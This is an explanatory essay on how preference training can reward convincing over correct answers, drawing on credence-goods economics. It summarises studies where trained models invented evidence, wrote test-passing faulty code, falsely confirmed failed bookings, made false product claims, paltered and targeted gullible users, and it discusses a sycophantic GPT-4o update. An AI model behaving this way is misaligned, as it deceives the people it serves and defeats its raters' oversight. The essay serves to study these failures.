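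In an early example of raters misjudging behavior, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of it. A developer who knew that the raters thought the hand was holding the ball could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward that instead. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

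In one mathematical model, people value a piece of work by its features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. A rater's score is the sum of the values of the features the rater believes are present. Suppose a rater gives a program 2 points only because it seems valid, and misses a security flaw in it. If the rater has not noticed a flaw in any of the programs, the scores contain no information about how bad flaws are, so even a rule that rewards security flaws would fit all the feedback.

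Now suppose the rater sees another valid program, notices the flaw in it and gives it −8 points. The difference between the two scores shows that this rater deducts 10 points for a flaw. The developer can then correct the first program's score from 2 to −8, even though the rater still has not noticed its flaw. Similarly, raters who recognize that combining alcohol and sleeping pills is dangerous reveal how they would value a warning about ibuprofen if they knew the facts.

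However, the developer must know both which features each answer has and which ones the rater believes it has, so the flaw in the first program must already have been identified. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large AI model for both purposes. Those representations do not have to match the rater's concepts exactly, as long as they can express every pattern of values and judgments that the rater's concepts can. People would then supply the values and the AI model would supply the facts, but the paper is theoretical and does not test whether existing models can do this.

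Lang and colleagues ran a small simulation of a simpler version. In four settings where ordinary training failed, training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behavior in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the remaining setting, the first in the table, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the feedback could not show that the rater valued the two differently. The method also had the advantage of being given the simulated rater's exact beliefs. If the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

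Raters' preferences also depend on what they believe the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can drive along a cliff or take a longer, safer road. A rater who assumes perfect driving may prefer the cliff, and the trained car may fall off it. In a study with human participants, they found that changing participants' beliefs about the system's abilities changed their preferences. They also prove that, in a simple case where the rater misjudges one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the misjudgment. A rater of coding plans could make a similar mistake by choosing an ambitious plan that works only if the model carries out every later step perfectly.

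### The case that errors average out

Raters' errors may often cancel out. The 52% example shows how little knowledge a crowd needs, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) supports the same point with a simulation of answer selection. A judge picked the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 candidates, using scores with a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality. The selected answer achieved 50.2% of the improvement a perfect judge would have. A poor judge of this kind reduces the gain but does not make the answers worse, however many candidates there are.

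Raters' random mistakes can be informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, if raters choose one answer 80% of the time, that rate shows how much they prefer it. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only which answer is better. Emmons distinguishes this random noise from the errors raters make because they never knew a relevant fact.

Rater errors cancel only if they are unrelated to the features that training can increase, and if the few raters who know the answer are enough to tip the majority. The simulation meets the first condition by design, because its judge has no weakness that a candidate answer could exploit. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* contrasts the simulation with an experiment by Gao and co-authors, in which training against a fixed reward model kept raising the model's score while true quality rose and then fell.

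Using different kinds of judges may also be an easier way to get independent errors than adding more judges of the same kind. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well AI models detect one another's errors. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they knew more. Diversity helps only when at least one judge knows the answer.

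### The claim that judging is easier than producing

People can recognize a good meal without being able to cook it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, alignment researcher Jan Leike calls this asymmetry a very general principle and a reason for optimism about human oversight of AI. If it holds for expert answers, raters could supervise a model that answers better than they can.

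There is some theoretical support for the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that producing a solution requires searching through a vast number of possibilities, whereas judging one does not. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that people find it easier to recognize a name in a list than to recall it. Raters in preference training have an even easier task, because they only compare two answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that anyone who can verify single answers can also tell a right answer from a wrong one, but someone who can tell them apart cannot necessarily verify a single answer. Comparison also yields less information, since the preferred answer may still be wrong.

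There is also experimental evidence, although it is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models attempt very hard mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But this takes little skill, because a checker that approved every step would match the share of correct steps exactly, and one that rejected every step would exceed it where most steps were wrong.

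The asymmetry also has exceptions. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike grants that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He thinks what matters is whether the principle holds for the task at hand, and argues that it does for academic research. When giving advice, it is easy to write a confident "this is safe", but checking that claim means ruling out every relevant danger.

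Credence goods are an exception by definition. The owner of a broken car can neither repair it nor judge the repair. Similarly, a physician may find it easier to check medical advice than to write it, while a layperson can do neither. A rater who does not know that ibuprofen interacts with blood pressure medicine would not notice that an answer overlooks it. For the objection to succeed, judging must be easy enough for the actual raters in the time they have.

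Judging must also stay easy as the model improves. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* requires a good checker to be accurate, cheap to run and robust, where robust means that a model trained against the checker cannot systematically gain approval for false claims. The usual examples of easy judging show only that people judge well when the answers haven't been selected for persuasiveness. Computer checks of mathematical proofs are robust, but as *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes, many important tasks are hard to formalize, and a formal definition of correctness can itself be wrong.

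### Honesty learned on checkable questions

Raters can reliably check many answers, such as simple arithmetic or a summary of a short text. A model that learns to answer these questions truthfully may also answer truthfully when nobody can check. Developers could encourage this by asking raters only about work they can judge correctly, an approach researchers call easy-to-hard generalization.

To estimate this effect roughly, suppose raters choose the right answer 90% of the time on questions they can check and 40% of the time on the others. If the comparisons are evenly split and the reward model cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, it learns from a 65% majority for right answers. With β at 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give the right or wrong answer, the trained model would give the right answer more than 99% of the time on both kinds. Training would still favor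 the right answer as long as more than a fifth of the comparisons involved checkable questions.

This requires the reward model to recognize correct answers to questions where raters do not. It must also apply the same standard to every subject, although a capable model can easily tell medical questions from arithmetic ones. If it treats them separately, it will follow the 60% majority that favors polished wrong answers on the medical questions. A preference for polish learned from medical questions can also affect how it scores answers that raters could have checked.

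Asking raters only about work they can check removes the misleading labels, but the remaining labels fit two different rules: "say what is true" and "say what the rater will accept as true." The rules earn different rewards only where raters are wrong, and the training data no longer contain such cases. Which rule a model learns depends on its earlier training and on which rule is easier to learn. The first may well be simpler, because it does not require knowing what raters believe, but no amount of feedback on checkable questions can confirm that the model has learned it.

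## Experiments on whether preference training makes models more convincing than correct

Researchers testing whether training on approval favors convincing answers over correct ones need questions whose answers they know but raters struggle to check. They can then see whether training raises approval, correctness or both. In the best-known such experiment, approval rose while correctness barely changed. A later review of the experiment's code found faults that put part of this result in doubt.

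### Reading questions and programs

Wen and colleagues gave language models a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

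The researchers taught small open models each task from examples and then trained them further against a reward. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in this same task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for the programming task, so they watched how their raters checked programs. The raters wrote only two or three simple tests for each one, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the full set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

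People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

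| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

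Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates before and after are both based on wrong answers to the same questions.

After training with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance at judging whether answers were correct. Their error rate rose by nearly 16 points, while their approval rate rose by only 6. If correctness stayed the same, then out of every hundred answers they must have approved about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more right ones, so training apparently made right answers harder to recognize too.

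Raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors when judging the trained model, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the model made up was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. The wrong answer counts as undertreatment, and the invented evidence resembles overcharging because the model presents it as coming from the passage.

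The trained model's programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. But wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The rater could easily find the error in the earlier model's program but missed the faults in the trained model's program.

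This experiment uses short time limits as an imperfect substitute for limited expertise. A reader with another fifteen minutes could have found the answer in the passage, but a lay rater could spend an hour on the ibuprofen answer without noticing the missing warning, unless he looked it up. The raters also had to judge whether an answer was correct and earned a bonus for judging correctly, whereas raters in ordinary preference training often just pick the better of two answers.

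### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) repeated the reading task with the general reward model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. As in the original experiment, the reward rose but correctness did not improve. However, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original experiment's model had already answered B to 88.5% of questions before it was trained against the reward. A model that always answers B is right about half the time without using the passage.

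A possible explanation is in the code, which cut the passages to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, and it judged the text insufficient in about 86% to 88% of examples. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with no part of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

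In the reading task, the model was what the economists would call a seller who cannot make a diagnosis, like a mechanic who has to recommend a repair without opening the hood. Its wrong answers there are therefore weak evidence of whether training leads a model to answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. Part of the gain may come from the model finishing its responses more often, since early in training it sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer.

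They also restored the faults while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their repeat of the original experiment. So the faults alone were not enough to cause that decline, and the older model or the different prompt must have contributed. Wen and colleagues had claimed only that correctness barely improved, which would fit a run where the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance.

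The corrected run did not involve human raters. After training, the model still answered more than a quarter of questions wrongly, and nobody measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. They found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have favored dense programs, which could partly explain why the trained model's code was so hard to read.

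According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as part of the design, arguing that raters with little time cannot check a long article either and that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information, and that Wen's paper never mentions these features of the setup. An appendix to the paper does list the reward model's inputs, which do not include the passage, but it does not mention the cuts. Wen's team also argued that common training software shortens inputs in the same way, so companies without the computing power to train on long texts may have the same problem.

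### What remains of the 2024 result

Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training with hired raters encourages a model to mislead, though they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to do so. Their doubt is justified for the reading task. The programming result is more reliable, because most of the problems were complete and the reward closely matched what raters checked.

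The human measurements still show that the wrong answers of these particular models fooled more people after training, and the reward was probably a cause. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and compared them with the others on 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. These models probably received the same shortened texts. If so, the shortening alone cannot explain why the other models became so persuasive.

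A reward model without the passage resembles a lay rater judging an expert answer, such as the one about ibuprofen, because both lack the decisive fact. In the original reading task, neither the model nor the reward model could usually determine the right answer, and in the corrected version both could. Credence goods are a third case, in which the model can find the right answer but the rater cannot recognize it.

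### Shopping assistants that know the product

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation by simulating a shop, where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions. The assistant has a list of their features, while the customer has to ask about them. A large language model plays the customer and also compares conversations to produce the training data, so the raters are simulated.

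The experiment scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the average purchase score fell below zero, so by the end customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the trained assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

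A television's resolution is an experience quality, because customers can tell after delivery whether it matches what was promised. The problem arose because the simulated customers gave their ratings too early. When they saw the outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, satisfaction and purchase scores rose together. In Liang and colleagues' online study with real participants, the assistant trained this way also produced better purchases and more satisfied customers.

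A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often a small Llama model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
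| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the product facts and recorded the probability it gave to each option. These probabilities remained much more accurate than its statements to customers. Like the Indian doctors who gave better treatment in their private clinics, the model could do better than it did, so ignorance alone would not explain what it told customers.

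Training also made paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements, more common and more harmful. One example is praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering in a conversation lowered the customer's purchase score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, more than any other form of misleading language in the study. The reassuring ibuprofen answer would mislead in the same way.

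These large effects come from small models trained on a narrow task that rewarded optimistic claims. On a broader set of questions to 100 kinds of assistant, including many that give expert guidance, forms of misleading language increased by only 8% to 10%. An AI judge did the labeling. It usually matched the majority of human labelers, but those labelers often disagreed about what counted as misleading, so small differences deserve less weight than the change in plainly false claims.

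### Failed bookings and gullible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest experimental case of a model claiming to have done work it had not done. The study trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it.

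After a few rounds of training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded when it had not. In other conversations it tried to talk them out of the trip, or acted as if it had not yet tried to book. When it falsely confirmed a booking, it claimed credit for a service it had not provided and left the user without a ticket.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filter could stop the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter often missed this. Verifiability in a repair market similarly prevents sellers from charging for work they didn't do, but doesn't prevent them from doing the wrong repair.

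In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the others suitable advice. Taxi drivers in Athens similarly took longer detours with passengers who said they did not know the city.

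Such targeting is hard to detect with standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, on which the trained models often scored close to the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy-like conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

Williams and colleagues wrote the scenarios and simulated users who would reward bad behavior, so the study shows what training can produce under such conditions but not how common those conditions are. The study also looked at feedback from users instead of hired raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it cannot tailor a deception to that person. It can still benefit from weaknesses that most raters share, such as failing to notice a booking error.

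### Agreement with users and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy was an early sign of problems with training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and co-authors, who found that AI assistants tended to confirm users' beliefs and presented some evidence that preference training contributed. It remained unclear how much of the tendency came from that training and how much from the text the models had learned from earlier. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy often becomes stronger after preference training. Sharma's team also tested whether such a model could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the model in that test had been told to deceive.

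In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the simulated shop, ratings that people gave before seeing the consequences had the same weakness.

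OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to hold back future releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

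Unlike the laboratory studies, OpenAI's update provides evidence from real users of a leading product, but it is weaker evidence about causes. The update also changed the model's memory and its use of recent data, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. The company published no figures on whether the updated model's answers were less accurate. The feedback also came from users, who have a greater personal stake in the answers than hired raters do.

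In a rough comparison from this episode, experienced judges came closer than ordinary users to noticing the problem. But the judges' expertise was in how a chatbot should behave, not in medicine or law. None of these studies had physicians and lay people rate the same medical answers, or lawyers and clients rate the same legal advice. Such a comparison would show directly how often a lay rater prefers an answer that an expert would reject.

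### Length, confidence and the number of claims

Long answers are the most commonly suspected form of overtreatment. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and co-authors trained a model using a reward model built from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The trained model's answers became longer and worse. Neither this result nor the other findings Wen and colleagues cite on long and assertive answers establish whether people respond to the length itself, the confident tone or the amount of information.

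Experiments on political persuasion help separate these explanations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. In some conditions, the language model produced at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one that a reward model predicted would shift the listener's opinion most.

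With open models, this selection raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Models made more claims when they were more persuasive, and the extra claims tended to be less reliable. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since one model that the researchers told to use made-up information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect of making extra claims than a successful strategy of lying.

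This experiment rewarded changes of opinion rather than raters' approval, and it used the reward to select among finished replies instead of retraining the model. It still resembles preference training in that people's reactions determined which replies the reward model favored. Selection had a much smaller effect on well-trained commercial models, an average gain of 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

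The same study compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which it treats as the same size and different only in their later training. The newer version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more but had a share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower. OpenAI released the newer version a month before the sycophantic update. It has not disclosed enough about its training to tell whether training on human preferences caused these differences.

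More recent models can be more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with both groups and with ordinary people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

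The models' advantage over the human persuaders depended far more on the volume of information than on confident wording. Models wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the models had to match human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models hedged less than the human persuaders but also used fewer emphatic words, and accounting for these differences did not reduce their lead.

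Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A rater judging a detailed answer on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position, which suggests that a long list of specific claims can win approval whether or not the claims are true.

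Hackenburg and colleagues instructed finished models to persuade. They did not compare models before and after training on approval, so their study does not test preference training. They mainly measured opinion on political questions, which often have no single right answer. They show that a developer can now produce convincing text cheaply and in large quantities, so training that rewards convincing answers would have plenty to select from.

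Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect preference training, because raters usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it.

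## Diagnosis, expert raters and second opinions

A mechanic who diagnoses cars but sells no repairs earns nothing by recommending a new engine. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* calls this separation of diagnosis and treatment perhaps the simplest way to ensure honest service. Separating the two would remove the motive of the Chinese doctors who wrote insured patients more expensive prescriptions only when they stood to receive a kickback.

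*Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* studies a market in which the expert can skimp on the diagnosis and lie about what it showed. The buyer can pay only according to a personal judgment of whether the treatment worked, much as training rewards a model according to a rater's judgment. The paper proves that the best outcome is always attainable if one expert diagnoses and another treats. If one expert does both, the best outcome is guaranteed to be attainable only when the buyer and the expert are perfectly patient. However, this buyer judges the treatment after receiving it, which a rater usually cannot do.

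Most garages both diagnose and repair cars because splitting the jobs would duplicate work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote Darby and Karni's remark that a repair is easier "while the transmission or belly is open", since a second expert would have to open everything again. A written answer is easier to pass to a second expert. A pharmacist can check a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen by reading it, though on a harder question the reviewer may have to repeat most of the research.

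In preference training, the model both works out what the question requires and writes the answer. The rater is an outside diagnostician. A hired rater normally earns the same whichever answer wins, so they have no financial motive to favor the reassuring one. But they may not know enough or look hard enough.

### Diagnostic effort that the buyer cannot see

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, study experts who must put in effort to find out which service a buyer needs. The buyer cannot observe this effort or tell a careless recommendation from a careful one, so an expert who doesn't expect to be compared with others can skip the effort and lose nothing.

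Second opinions restore some of the incentive to investigate. Suppose a fault has ten equally likely causes. Two mechanics who both investigate will name the same cause, but one who guesses has only a one-in-ten chance of matching a careful colleague. A buyer who waits until two mechanics agree will rarely reward a guess.

Still, an expert will make the effort only if winning the customer is worth it, and price competition reduces what the winner earns. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that this competition leaves the market short of the best outcome possible when effort is hidden, and that limiting it with price controls increases welfare.

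The example with ten causes also works only if guesses are scattered. If every lazy mechanic blames the battery, they will all agree without opening the hood, and the buyer will take their agreement as confirmation.

### How search keeps sellers honest

In *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993), customers' search for several opinions and experts' concern for their reputation can each keep experts honest. Search tends to have this effect when another diagnosis is cheap, and reputation when one is expensive.

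Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, point out a puzzle in Wolinsky's model. Experts cannot remain completely honest, no matter how little it costs buyers to search. Buyers who expect honesty accept the first recommendation, and once nobody seeks a second opinion, experts can cheat unnoticed and profit from it.

Their own model avoids this trap because its experts also differ in ways buyers notice, such as manner or availability. Even buyers who trust every expert therefore visit several to find one who suits them, and may discover a cheat by accident. The model assumes liability without verifiability, so experts are tempted to overcharge for small problems.

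Let *s* be the cost of one more visit, λ the weight a buyer gives to a good match, and *F*(*x*) the share of experts whose match with the buyer is *x* or worse. The buyer keeps searching until the match reaches a cutoff *v*\*, at which the cost of another visit equals the expected improvement:

$$s \;=\; \lambda \int_{v^*}^{\bar v} \big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx,$$

where *v̄* is the best possible match. For example, let matches be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with λ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.04. The cutoff is then 0.6, and buyers leave 60% of the first experts they visit. If there are many experts and all but one are honest, the one who overcharges keeps only buyers who came to him first and liked him enough to stay. That is 40% of the business he would have had by being honest, because everyone else sees a cheaper offer. Overcharging pays only if it earns him more than 2.5 times as much per customer.

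Better matching can weaken this check on overcharging. Suppose a website removes every expert whose match is below 0.5. Buyers are better matched on average, but they leave after only 43% of first visits, and overcharging pays once it earns about 1.8 times as much as honest treatment. Liu and Moriya also find that price competition makes honesty harder to sustain, because it reduces the profit on the cheap treatment.

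Two answers sampled from the same model do not give a rater an independent second opinion. Comparing them can expose an error that the model makes only some of the time, but an error it makes nearly every time will usually appear in both.

### Customers who mention another opinion

*On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether real sellers behave better when a customer has already consulted someone else. Seven undercover customers took computers to 103 repair shops in four German cities. Each computer's only fault was two broken memory modules, which an expert should have been able to identify within ten minutes. Some customers just asked for a repair. Others added that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, and a third group said that the other shop had called the problem irreparable, which was wrong.

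| What the customer mentioned | Shops that fixed the computer | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| No other opinion | 25 of 33 (76%) | €189 |
| A hardware problem | 23 of 34 (68%) | €212 |
| An irreparable hardware problem | 27 of 34 (79%) | €242 |

The success rates did not differ significantly. Customers who mentioned another opinion paid about 20% more than those who mentioned none, but when each group was compared separately, only the one with the wrong diagnosis paid significantly more.

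Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops may expect a customer on a second visit to accept whatever they recommend. A customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis also reveals that he knows little about computers. The shops that failed to fix the computer probably lacked skill, since almost anyone can open a repair shop in Germany.

This result agrees with the Zurich dental study, in which mentioning a pending opinion made no clear difference. The two studies show that announcing a second opinion is a weak threat. They don't show how much a buyer gains by using one, because neither let the customer compare two recommendations and choose between them. In a laboratory experiment by Mimra and co-authors, cited by Bindra and colleagues, second opinions did make the market more efficient. Buyers can also inform themselves before visiting an expert. *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic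 effort of experts* (Agarwal, Liu and Prasad, 2019) reports experiments in which this worked better than having no information.

The quality of the second opinion matters too. In four experiments, *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* by Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew if they knew the second opinion was of low quality, and shrank if they knew it was good. A weak reviewer may therefore be worse than none, at least when the first adviser is a person who feels less responsible once somebody else is checking.

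A second opinion can also be biased. The chatbot that patients consulted in the Chinese hospital experiment warned against medicines and freely recommended tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since the patient and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their doctors and less inclined to follow the doctors' advice.

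### What expert raters add

The most direct remedy for the ibuprofen question is to have a pharmacist rate the answers. In 2023, Rein and co-authors used difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to measure how much expertise can matter. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. People who had or were working toward a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question.

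The experts still missed about a third of the questions, though their accuracy was 74% when slips they later recognized were excluded. A specialist's label is far better evidence than a lay rater's, but a developer who collects only one per question will record many mistakes. The experts were also answering questions themselves, and comparing a model's answers may be easier.

Even trained raters often disagree. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Those comparisons covered everyday requests, so much of the disagreement was presumably about taste. Two pharmacists who agree that the woman should avoid ibuprofen may still disagree about how firmly to tell her.

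Adding many cheap lay judgments to a few expensive specialist ones can make preference data worse. Suppose that on hard questions specialists prefer the right answer 80% of the time and lay raters 40%, and that a specialist's comparison costs five times as much. If a developer has 250 specialist comparisons, adding 750 lay comparisons raises the cost by 60% and lowers the share of votes for the right answers from 80% to 50%, so the developer would be better off without them even if they were free.

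It makes sense to send specialists only the questions that lay raters tend to get wrong, but someone has to recognize those questions first, which is itself a diagnosis. The question about ibuprofen and a sore back looks routine to anyone who doesn't know about the interaction.

### Hidden test questions

Developers also need to know whether their raters are paying attention. Liu and colleagues find that comparing a rater's choices with an expert's is a poor test of attention when people can legitimately prefer different answers. If 70% of attentive people would choose the first answer, an attentive rater and an attentive expert agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who flips a coin.

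One proposal is to check raters' consistency by repeating comparisons. A rater with a settled preference should make the same choice on the repeat, whereas one who chooses at random will do so half the time. This check measures attention but not knowledge. A rater who has never heard of a drug interaction can pass by choosing the reassuring answer twice.

A different approach is to hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive two requirements for such questions. Their answers must be nearly certain, since a rater who fails a debatable question may just disagree with the answer. They must also look like the ordinary questions, or raters will try hard only on the test questions. The paper recommends using a few tens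 to a hundred of them.

A handful of test questions is not enough, because raters adjust their effort to the test. The more reliable the test, the closer to the pass mark they can safely let their effort fall, so it stays uncertain whether they will pass. With the best possible test, the variance of the outcome shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. If a rater's effort were fixed at a level above the pass mark, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially as *n* grew.

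In an experiment with 90 people recruited through the website Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared such questions with a standard attention check that tells the rater which option to select. Raters who got every test question right were more accurate on the ordinary questions than raters who missed at least one. This gap was larger with the hidden questions than with the standard check, so the hidden questions better identified good raters.

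To find suitable questions cheaply, the paper picks the comparisons about which a reward model is most certain. On most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. This is risky for expert questions, because a reward model can be most certain where lay raters share a mistake. If the ibuprofen comparison became a test question with the reassuring answer marked as correct, the pharmacist would lose the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the candidates, and that step seems essential in specialist fields.

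### Choosing an expert without being one

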